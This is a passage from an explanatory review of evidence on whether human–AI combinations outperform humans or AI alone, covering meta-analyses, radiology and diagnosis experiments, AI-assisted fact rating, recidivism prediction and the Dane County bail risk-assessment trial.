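In almost all the experiments, the human and the AI each did the whole task, and the human usually made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one of them, by Patrick Hemmer and others, a model handled the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person and left the rest to a person, a form of deferral. The combination was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for humans alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. Dividing the work did not always help, though. In another of the three, people edited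 an AI's summaries of posts, and the edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

### What the average leaves out

The search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the systems were not generative AI. Of the 370 effect sizes, 65 came from experiments in which researchers simulated the AI's output. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, were the participants for 164. The average effect was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, although critics worry that results from crowdworkers may not apply to judges and doctors.

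The settings were also artificial. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 studies and found that every result came from a laboratory or online experiment. Participants typically worked through 30 cases in a single session with no practice.

The comparison with the better party is also stricter than the choice a court faces, because a court has to choose before it knows the scores. Chance can inflate the higher score too. If humans and AI are equally good, the AI's score is exact, and 20 people do the task alone, the higher of the two measured scores will be about 0.09 standard deviations too high on average. This bias shrinks with more participants and vanishes when one party is clearly better, so it can explain only a small part of the −0.23.

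The first version of the paper covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. One referee asked for more years and tasks, and another recommended dropping the GPT-3 work. The authors did both. A referee also objected to using the term "weak synergy" when the AI improves the human's performance but gains nothing from the human, because the term would then apply to Google and Photoshop. The authors renamed it "human augmentation".

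A harder objection, from the referee who had questioned the choice of tasks, was that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to catch rare, serious errors, which average performance does not measure. According to Nature Human Behaviour's review file, the authors responded by adding a passage on measures that weight errors by severity and by noting that augmentation is a suitable standard in such settings. This answers only part of the objection, because augmentation cannot show whether the human catches the AI's worst mistakes. That requires a comparison with the AI alone on the cases where those mistakes occur, and an experiment in which each participant sees 30 cases will seldom include an error that happens once in a thousand.

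Tests found signs of publication bias toward positive results for augmentation but not for complementarity. The augmentation estimate of 0.64 may therefore be too high, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not adjust it.

### Feedback and learning

Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues, in a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, argue that this lack of feedback makes human–AI combinations look worse than they need to be. A person who learns the correct answer after each case can work out when the AI is reliable and when she is.

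They re-estimated the average difference in performance between the human-AI combination and the better of the two alone, using a Bayesian method that also allows for publication bias. Each interval below has a 95 percent probability of containing the true average, given the model.

| Condition | Effect sizes | Average g | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
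| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The data are only 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it does not, which is weak evidence that feedback helps in general. For studies with AI explanations the ratio is 21, which is strong evidence. A benefit from feedback in these studies would explain why explanations made no difference in the 2024 averages, because an explanation may mislead people who have no way to check it.

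Even so, the result for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes from four studies, and its interval includes zero. None of the ten studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect did stay the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the earlier paper's other factors, one at a time. The two papers also report different numbers of effect sizes involving explanations, with 142 in the first and 172 in the second.

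Courts are poorly suited to this kind of learning. A judge may not find out for months, if ever, that a defendant she released missed his hearing, and she gets no feedback on the defendants she detains (the selective labels problem). Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### Generative AI

In the 2024 paper, the average effect of combining humans and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, although the 2023 figure could easily be zero. A much larger analysis by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests that the rise did not continue. It covers only experiments with generative AI and shares almost no papers with the earlier analysis. By October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

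As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone, with a g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. The estimated shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap, so the difference is not evidence that combinations have become worse.

The estimate for complementarity rests on much less data than the estimate for augmentation. Unlike the 2024 paper, the new analysis included studies that had not tested the AI alone, and most had not. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used to estimate complementarity. Smaller experiments again reported larger augmentation, so the 0.53 may be inflated. The analysis also required peer review, which excludes the newest studies, so the average probably lags behind current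 models. Some of the first papers came from twelve earlier reviews, none of which was about law.

Dividing the work between human and AI was associated with better results on both standards, which is consistent with the case for deferral. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, contrary to the 2024 result. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because they tested many overlapping factors without correcting for multiple comparisons.

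AI agents did most of the analysis. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. A model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90 percent of those made at screening and 83 percent of those made after full reading, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked another 30 papers per stage themselves. Even when a check of 30 papers finds no errors, up to about 10 percent of all the papers could still contain one. The researchers also acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

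Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, that the combination did not always outperform the model alone in studies that tested clinicians, a language model and the two together. Three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Clinicians with the model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with an interval from 4.2 minutes faster to 5.0 minutes slower. The quality of clinical documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36 percent, high enough to undermine the gain.

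## Controlled experiments in medicine, content rating and recidivism prediction

### Radiologists with an accurate model

Averages over hundreds of experiments show that people often gain less from a model than they could. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to find out what goes wrong when people read a model's output. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and asked them to diagnose past patients from a set of 324 at Stanford. One part of the fieldwork ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration entry, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input is the X-ray, and it gives a probability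 for each of several conditions.

Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and all three. For each condition, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or a follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists at another hospital as the right answer.

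CheXpert's AUC for the two main conditions was 0.85, higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists. The best weighted combination of the radiologists' and the AI's estimates reached 0.88, so there was some room for complementarity. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate on average. They did take the probabilities into account, since their estimates were 18 percent closer to the AI's when they could see them. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did reduce the radiologists' average error, by 4 percent.

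The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when the probability was intermediate. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that the patient was healthy. Radiologists who weighed the AI's predictions correctly could not have done worse in this way.

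To find the mistake, the researchers needed each radiologist's estimate for the same patient with and without the AI. Thirty-three radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group therefore read the same 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 gave their own estimate first and then saw the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

log odds of the final estimate = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds of the radiologist's own estimate)

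A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what she already knows. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, an error the researchers call *automation neglect*. In that version they also treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues built into their theory. Automation neglect alone would only have made the gains smaller, because a radiologist who moves too little still moves in the right direction, whereas correlation neglect can move her in the wrong direction.

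Suppose that 20 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40 percent chance that this patient has it. The AI, which has analyzed the same shadow, estimates 30 percent. If 30 percent of all patients with this pair of estimates have the condition, she should lower her estimate to 30 percent. But the AI's estimate is higher than the 20 percent rate among all patients, so on its own it looks like evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, she would raise her estimate to about 45 percent.

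The data show the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists gave higher estimates with it than without it, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Where the theory predicts a move in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's output increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the theory predicts too small a move in the right direction, seeing the output reduced the error by 0.095.

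The researchers did not register this analysis of beliefs in advance, and specialists with similar training may share the radiologists' blind spots. But the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer, and paying for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect, in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Such a recommendation is closer to the "moderate risk" that a Kentucky judge sees.

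### Physicians with a language model

A doctor can question a language model about a case, which might make its advice easier to weigh. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested this in late 2023 with GPT-4, now several generations old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), they gave 50 physicians up to six *vignettes*, or short written case descriptions. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those with only their usual reference tools had 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial found neither complementarity nor clear augmentation.

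A 2025 follow-up, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. This time GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, either because the physicians had learned to use the model or because the task suited it better. They still scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so adding physicians to the model brought no measurable benefit.

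Human judgment can also improve a model's output. Kyle Lam and colleagues (2025) found that models ranked possible diagnoses better after receiving clinicians' pooled opinions, according to the trade article *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, though the number of cases was limited.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used diagnoses that physicians and language models had made without seeing one another's answers. They took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had entered for 2,133 vignettes on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors, and gave the same vignettes to five language models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4. The researchers first posted the results in June 2024 as *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential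 diagnoses*, so every model is at least two years old.

Their method has four steps:

1. Match each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease count as one answer.
2. Give each source a weight for its accuracy on a fifth of the cases. Each model gets its own weight, but the physicians share one because many of them solved only a few cases.
3. Score each diagnosis by the weight of its source divided by its place on that source's list.
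4. Add up the scores and rank the diagnoses. Measure accuracy on the other four-fifths of the cases.

Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. A model with a weight of 1.5 puts the clot first and pneumonia third. Pneumonia scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the clot scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the clot comes first on the combined list.

The five models together outperformed 85 percent of the physicians, but groups of physicians and models did better than either alone. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved the group slightly. Zöller and colleagues attribute the gains to physicians and models making different kinds of errors, since physicians often gave the right diagnosis when the models failed. Two members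 of the team co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

The advantage of combining human and AI judgments probably depends heavily on the type of question. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a statement on the study, says the advantage applies particularly to open-ended questions with many possible answers. If a doctor and a model are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they have given the same wrong answer. If there are thousands of possible diseases, they will often name different wrong ones, so a diagnosis they both name is much more likely to be right. A judge and a model deciding bail have little chance to reveal their mistakes by disagreeing in this way.

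### Rating the accuracy of AI-written text

Companies that develop language models pay people to check what the models write, and increasingly use other models for the same job. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, combined human and AI checking. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. The study treated higher-quality human ratings as the correct answers.

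The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. In a simple form of deferral, they accepted the verdict if that share was above 62 percent and otherwise took the majority opinion of several people recruited online.

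| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, majority opinion | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with humans on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with humans on the 280 who saw its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The unassisted combination made about 30 fewer mistakes than the AI alone, and the assisted one about 70 fewer. Both show complementarity in a task where the AI was clearly better overall. The combinations did better because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off from among the cut-offs that did best on these same sentences.

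### Which kinds of help made raters better or worse

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of showing the AI's work to the human raters, with about 72 people in each group. On the 280 difficult sentences, only one significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for raters without help.

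Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why. When the AI was right, raters who saw only the evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, up from 71.3 percent without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, about the same as the 61.5 percent without help. (The two figures without help imply an overall average of 67 percent, not 69.3, so one of these numbers may be wrong.) Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, at 86 percent, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, and neither did a format in which the AI argued for both answers.

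These benefits did not last. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their individual unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The AI's evidence no longer helped them, and its full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Splitting the work between the AI and unassisted raters now gave 90.3 percent accuracy. The earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent may therefore be partly due to practice, because people from previous rounds could take part in the assisted round.

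Two follow-ups found much smaller gains. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long texts, science and deception. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 416 people, Claude Sonnet and Gemini on tasks such as spotting deceptive AI behavior and unsafe plans.

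| Study | AI | Humans, majority | AI alone | Combined by a confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | fact-checking model | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | no average gain |

Xu and colleagues' gain of 0.4 points is about four of the 952 test questions. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The rule therefore could not identify the questions that people should have answered.

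In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people could have contributed much more. They were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the 3,957 items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have produced 78 percent accuracy. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two, human or AI.

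Advice made the raters less useful as a check on the AI. In one version, they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. On the items Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent without help. In another version, Gemini broke the task into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure about. On the items Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8 percent, compared with 36.2 percent without help. Help improved accuracy on the items the models got right, so overall accuracy changed by only a couple of percentage points.

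With Gemini's help, the raters reached 64.5 percent overall, about a point above Gemini alone. That could count as weak complementarity, but Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the changes, because raters were not randomly assigned to the different kinds of help. The loss of useful corrections also fits Xu and colleagues' results. When they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, accuracy on difficult questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mostly because people adopted answers that were already right.

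### Predicting who will reoffend

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the best-known experiment on recidivism, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 online workers. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with facts such as age, current charge and past offenses, and predicted whether each defendant would be rearrested within two years. The average worker was right 62 percent of the time. On the same defendants, COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time and the majority opinion of 20 workers 67 percent.

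But participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback probably explains the participants' good performance, since experiments without it found considerably lower human accuracy. One of those was *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), in which Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied the feedback and the amount of information. With feedback and short descriptions, people again did about as well as the algorithms. Without feedback, or with richer descriptions, the algorithms usually did better. In one comparison, on violent crime, COMPAS was right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people without feedback.

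Feedback helps partly because it teaches people how common reoffending is. Suppose 10 of every 100 defendants are rearrested for a violent crime, but a participant expects 40 to be. She flags 40 people, including 8 of the 10 who are rearrested. She is wrong about 32 people she flagged and 2 she missed, so she is right 66 percent of the time. After a few dozen answers, she notices that few defendants are rearrested and starts to flag only 10 people, 4 of whom are. She is now wrong about 12 people and right 88 percent of the time, although she catches half as many of those who are rearrested. Her accuracy has risen even though she is no better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. COMPAS's accuracy of nearly 90 percent is also high largely because violent rearrests are rare.

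Judges rarely get such feedback, so the laypeople in the 2018 experiment had an advantage over them, and the experiment cannot show that judges would match COMPAS.

Two experiments from 2019 tested the effect of showing people an algorithm's prediction before they answer. Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave 554 online workers descriptions of defendants, with or without a risk score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so the result was augmentation without complementarity. The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race.

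Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, accuracy would have risen by only 7 percentage points. Neither experiment used judges as participants, and both used conventional risk scores rather than language models.

### What vignettes leave out

The writer of a vignette has already selected the facts, so a participant in an experiment gets a few lines in which nearly everything is relevant. In practice, a doctor has to ask the patient the right questions and notice which answers matter, and a judge has to find the relevant facts in a police report, a victim's statement and two lawyers' arguments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Sharad Goel and colleagues, who call predictions made from vignettes "boosted" because people in real courts face much noisier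 information.

But vignettes also remove the best reason to involve a person, which is that the person may have information the AI lacks. Both read the same text, so the person can't, for example, hear a defendant's sister offer him a room in court. An experiment with vignettes may therefore make unaided people look better than they are at ignoring distractions and worse than they are at noticing what a model misses, and it is hard to know which effect is larger. The radiologist experiment avoids some of this by using real X-rays and medical notes, and it found that the notes helped. Its participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients.

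Predicting rearrest is only part of a judge's task. In sentencing, she may also consider punishment and deterrence, and in any decision she may worry about how a mistake will look. An online worker who earns a small bonus for accuracy has no reason to consider these things.

### Combining judgments by rule or advising a person

These experiments used two designs. In one, the human and the AI decide separately, and a rule combines their answers or chooses between them. In the other, the human sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. Courts almost always use the second design. The clearest cases of complementarity in these experiments, from Zöller and colleagues and from Jain and colleagues, used the first.

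When a person and an AI decide separately, they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Someone who has seen the AI's answer tends to repeat its errors, which leaves fewer that a rule combining the two decisions can correct. The results of the radiologist experiment also suggest an advantage to separate decisions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's output, given the cost of the radiologist's time. They assigned most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI. Many more would have gone to radiologists with the AI if the radiologists had weighed its predictions correctly.

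However, a rule for choosing between human and AI answers can rely on confidence only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), call this *metacognitive sensitivity* and distinguish it from calibration. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot show which answers to reject. Using 28,997 human judgments of distorted images and the outputs of 20 versions of older image classifiers, they simulated a rule that follows whichever party is more likely to be right, given its stated confidence. A less accurate partner sometimes led to better combined decisions than a more accurate one, because its confidence was more informative.

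This helps explain why Jain and colleagues succeeded where the follow-ups mostly did not. Their AI's confidence separated the sentences it could judge from those it could not, and people did better than the AI on the second group. Shi and colleagues found that stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73 percent of the time with Sonnet and 68 percent with Gemini. Both figures are better than chance, but their rules still did not reliably identify when to follow the humans.

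Rules also require more human opinions than they may seem to. Jain and colleagues needed several for each difficult sentence, while a bail hearing normally has only one judge. In bail cases, rules also face the same two obstacles as learned deferral, which are missing outcomes and decisions that the model makes instead of the judge.

A court could combine parts of both designs by asking the judge to record her own view before she sees the score. Agarwal and colleagues used this order with 35 of their radiologists and found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality, so it may not improve decisions by itself. But recording her view first would let the court count Campagner and colleagues' reliance patterns, at least for the defendants she released.

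## Randomized trials in courts, clinics and child protection

### The bail trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk assessment in about half of their bail hearings, chosen effectively at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the first randomized field trial of algorithmic risk assessments with judges. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

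The tool combined the PSA, the nine-factor pretrial score, with a local table that turned its scores into a recommendation. Court commissioners, who hold the first hearing after an arrest, used the tool. Most of the research calls them judges. They choose between a *signature bond*, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so a defendant given cash bail has to deposit the full amount or stay in jail.

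A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases, and she could ignore the recommendation. In both groups she had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes told her about the defendant's job, family or record.

The most detailed analyses use only the first 12 months of cases, with each case followed for a year. In the interim report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) counted 2,262 arrests in that period and warned that it was too early for firm conclusions. Imai and colleagues kept only the first hearing for each person, which left 1,891 cases.

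### How far judges followed the recommendations

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time. The counts in the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, support a different conclusion.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
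| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when they had not seen it and 76 percent when they had, so seeing it raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. If the judges' decisions had been unrelated to the PSA's recommendations, the two would have agreed in 57 percent of cases, given how often each chose cash bail. Judges saw the recommendation and departed from it in 232 cases. In 162 of these they were more lenient, setting a signature bond where the PSA had recommended cash bail.

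Judges set cash bail about as often with the printout (26 percent of cases) as without it (25 percent). But Greiner and colleagues found that the printout made bail types and amounts vary much less from case to case. This consistency would be an improvement only if judges were converging on better decisions.

### Comparing judges with and without the score

Nobody can count all of a judge's mistakes in bail cases because of the selective labels problem. In the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show that a randomized trial can still measure the difference in mistakes between judges with the score and judges without it.

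They count a decision as wrong in two situations. A *false negative* is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and a *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested after a signature bond. The false negatives are in the records. The false positives are not, but the method gets around this in three steps:

1. Because chance decided who got the printout, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble after a signature bond.
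2. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is a correct decision and visible in the records, or cash bail, which is a false positive.
3. If the share of visible correct decisions is one point higher in one group, its share of false positives must therefore be one point lower.

The counts that Imai and colleagues published illustrate the method. Without the printout, 211 of 943 defendants received a signature bond and were arrested again, and 494 received one and were not arrested again. With the printout, the numbers were 202 and 503 out of 948. False negatives therefore fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. The share of defendants who received a signature bond and were not arrested again rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. In total, the share of mistaken decisions was 1.7 points lower with the printout.

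The same calculation gives the following percentage-point changes in the three outcomes. The intervals come from a simple comparison of the two groups, without the statistical adjustments in the published analysis.

| Outcome | False negatives | False positives | All mistakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new crime | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −9.0 to 5.5 |
| Missed court date | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −6.6 to 8.1 |
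| New violent crime | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −3.0 to 7.0 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, also found no significant change in any type of error. The printout also did not clearly help judges see when to override it. The trial therefore gives no evidence of augmentation.

The method depends on the printout affecting defendants only through the judge's decision, but it may also affect them directly. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, describes half of the eligible defendants as having "received a PSA" at their hearing. A defendant who learns he is officially high risk might behave differently afterwards, whatever bail he is given.

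The same judges also handled cases with and without a PSA printout. If they learned from hundreds of printouts how the PSA weighs a missed court date, they could have applied that knowledge to the cases without a printout, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen, and cite an earlier check that supports their assumption.

### Comparing judges with the score alone

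The PSA alone did not determine bail in any group, but its recommendation is known for every case. Comparing it with the judges' decisions requires only the cases where the two differ, because when they match, both are right or both are wrong.

In 195 of the 943 cases without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. The outcome after a signature bond is known for all 195. If, for illustration, 60 of these defendants were arrested again, following the PSA would have corrected 60 mistakes and added 135. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows what would have happened after a signature bond. Following the PSA in those cases would have corrected 89 more mistakes if none of the defendants would have been arrested again, or added 89 if all of them would have been.

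In this example, the PSA alone could make anything from 14 fewer mistakes than the judge to 164 more, a range too wide to show which makes fewer. The PSA does produce more false positives, whatever the outcomes in the unknown cases, because it adds 135 unnecessary cash bails and removes at most 89. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges further by using both halves of the trial. Judges with the printout gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the PSA recommended one, and those people's outcomes help to fill in what is unknown in the half without the printout.

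For new crimes, the PSA alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judges, while the difference in false negatives was not significant. Its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judges' among non-white defendants. The preprint also reports significantly higher total error rates for the PSA on missed court dates and new violent crime.

How much this counts against the PSA depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is relative to the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone is preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is preferable. They tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly preferable.

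Part of the gap comes from where the county set its cut-offs. The PSA's recommendations were for cash bail in 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the judges, and a rule that sets bail more often normally produces more false positives. If a false positive is as bad as a false negative, bail is right only for people who are more likely than not to be arrested again, and only about a quarter of defendants were. A more lenient table built on the same scores might have done better. But a harsher rule should also miss fewer people who go on to offend, and the trial found no clear sign of that.

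The researchers also looked for a simple deferral rule for deciding when to show the judge the PSA. The best one they found shows it only when its scores for missed court dates and new crimes are relatively high and the violence flag is on. This would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

The researchers then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama3, an openly available language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama3 also produced more false positives than the judges, overall and in every subgroup, with no significant difference in false negatives in most comparisons. It is far behind current models. It also did not see the police affidavit or anything the lawyers said, so the result does not show how a language model would do with the judge's whole file.

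### What the trial could have detected

With 1,891 cases, the trial appears too small to reliably detect an effect of a plausible size on the judges' error rate, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider it "reasonably powered". The simple comparison would reliably detect only a change of about 10 percentage points or more in mistakes about new crime. Statistical adjustment could lower that figure somewhat.

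A change that large was hardly possible, because the printout raised agreement with the PSA by only 6 percentage points. It changed about 6 decisions in 100, unless it also pushed some judges away from the recommendation. Even if all of those changes had corrected mistakes, the error rate would have fallen by 6 points, and the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop.

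The 1,891 cases are around 40 percent of those enrolled, and including all of them would reduce the smallest detectable change only to almost 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method on interim data, although they published them in September 2025, after the final report on the trial had appeared.

This problem has less effect on the finding that the PSA alone gives more false positives. That finding comes from comparing the judges' decisions with every recommendation the PSA made, including those the judges disregarded, so it is based on many more disagreements.

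### The final report

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results from the full 30 months of cases. The printout moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond with the printout, compared with 58 percent without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

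These changes had no measurable consequences. New crimes followed in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. In the interim data, the PSA appeared to make judges more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men, but the summary of the final report does not mention such an effect.

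Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Results elsewhere are a little better but still modest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), published on a site that promotes the tool, gives AUCs of 0.55 to 0.68 across validation studies.

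The other explanation is that the type of bail has little effect on what defendants do. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would offend or miss court after a signature bond but not after, say, low cash bail. If the printout changes the type of bail for 6 defendants in 100, and the change affects the behavior of 5 percent of those, new crimes change by about 3 per 1,000 defendants, which is too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

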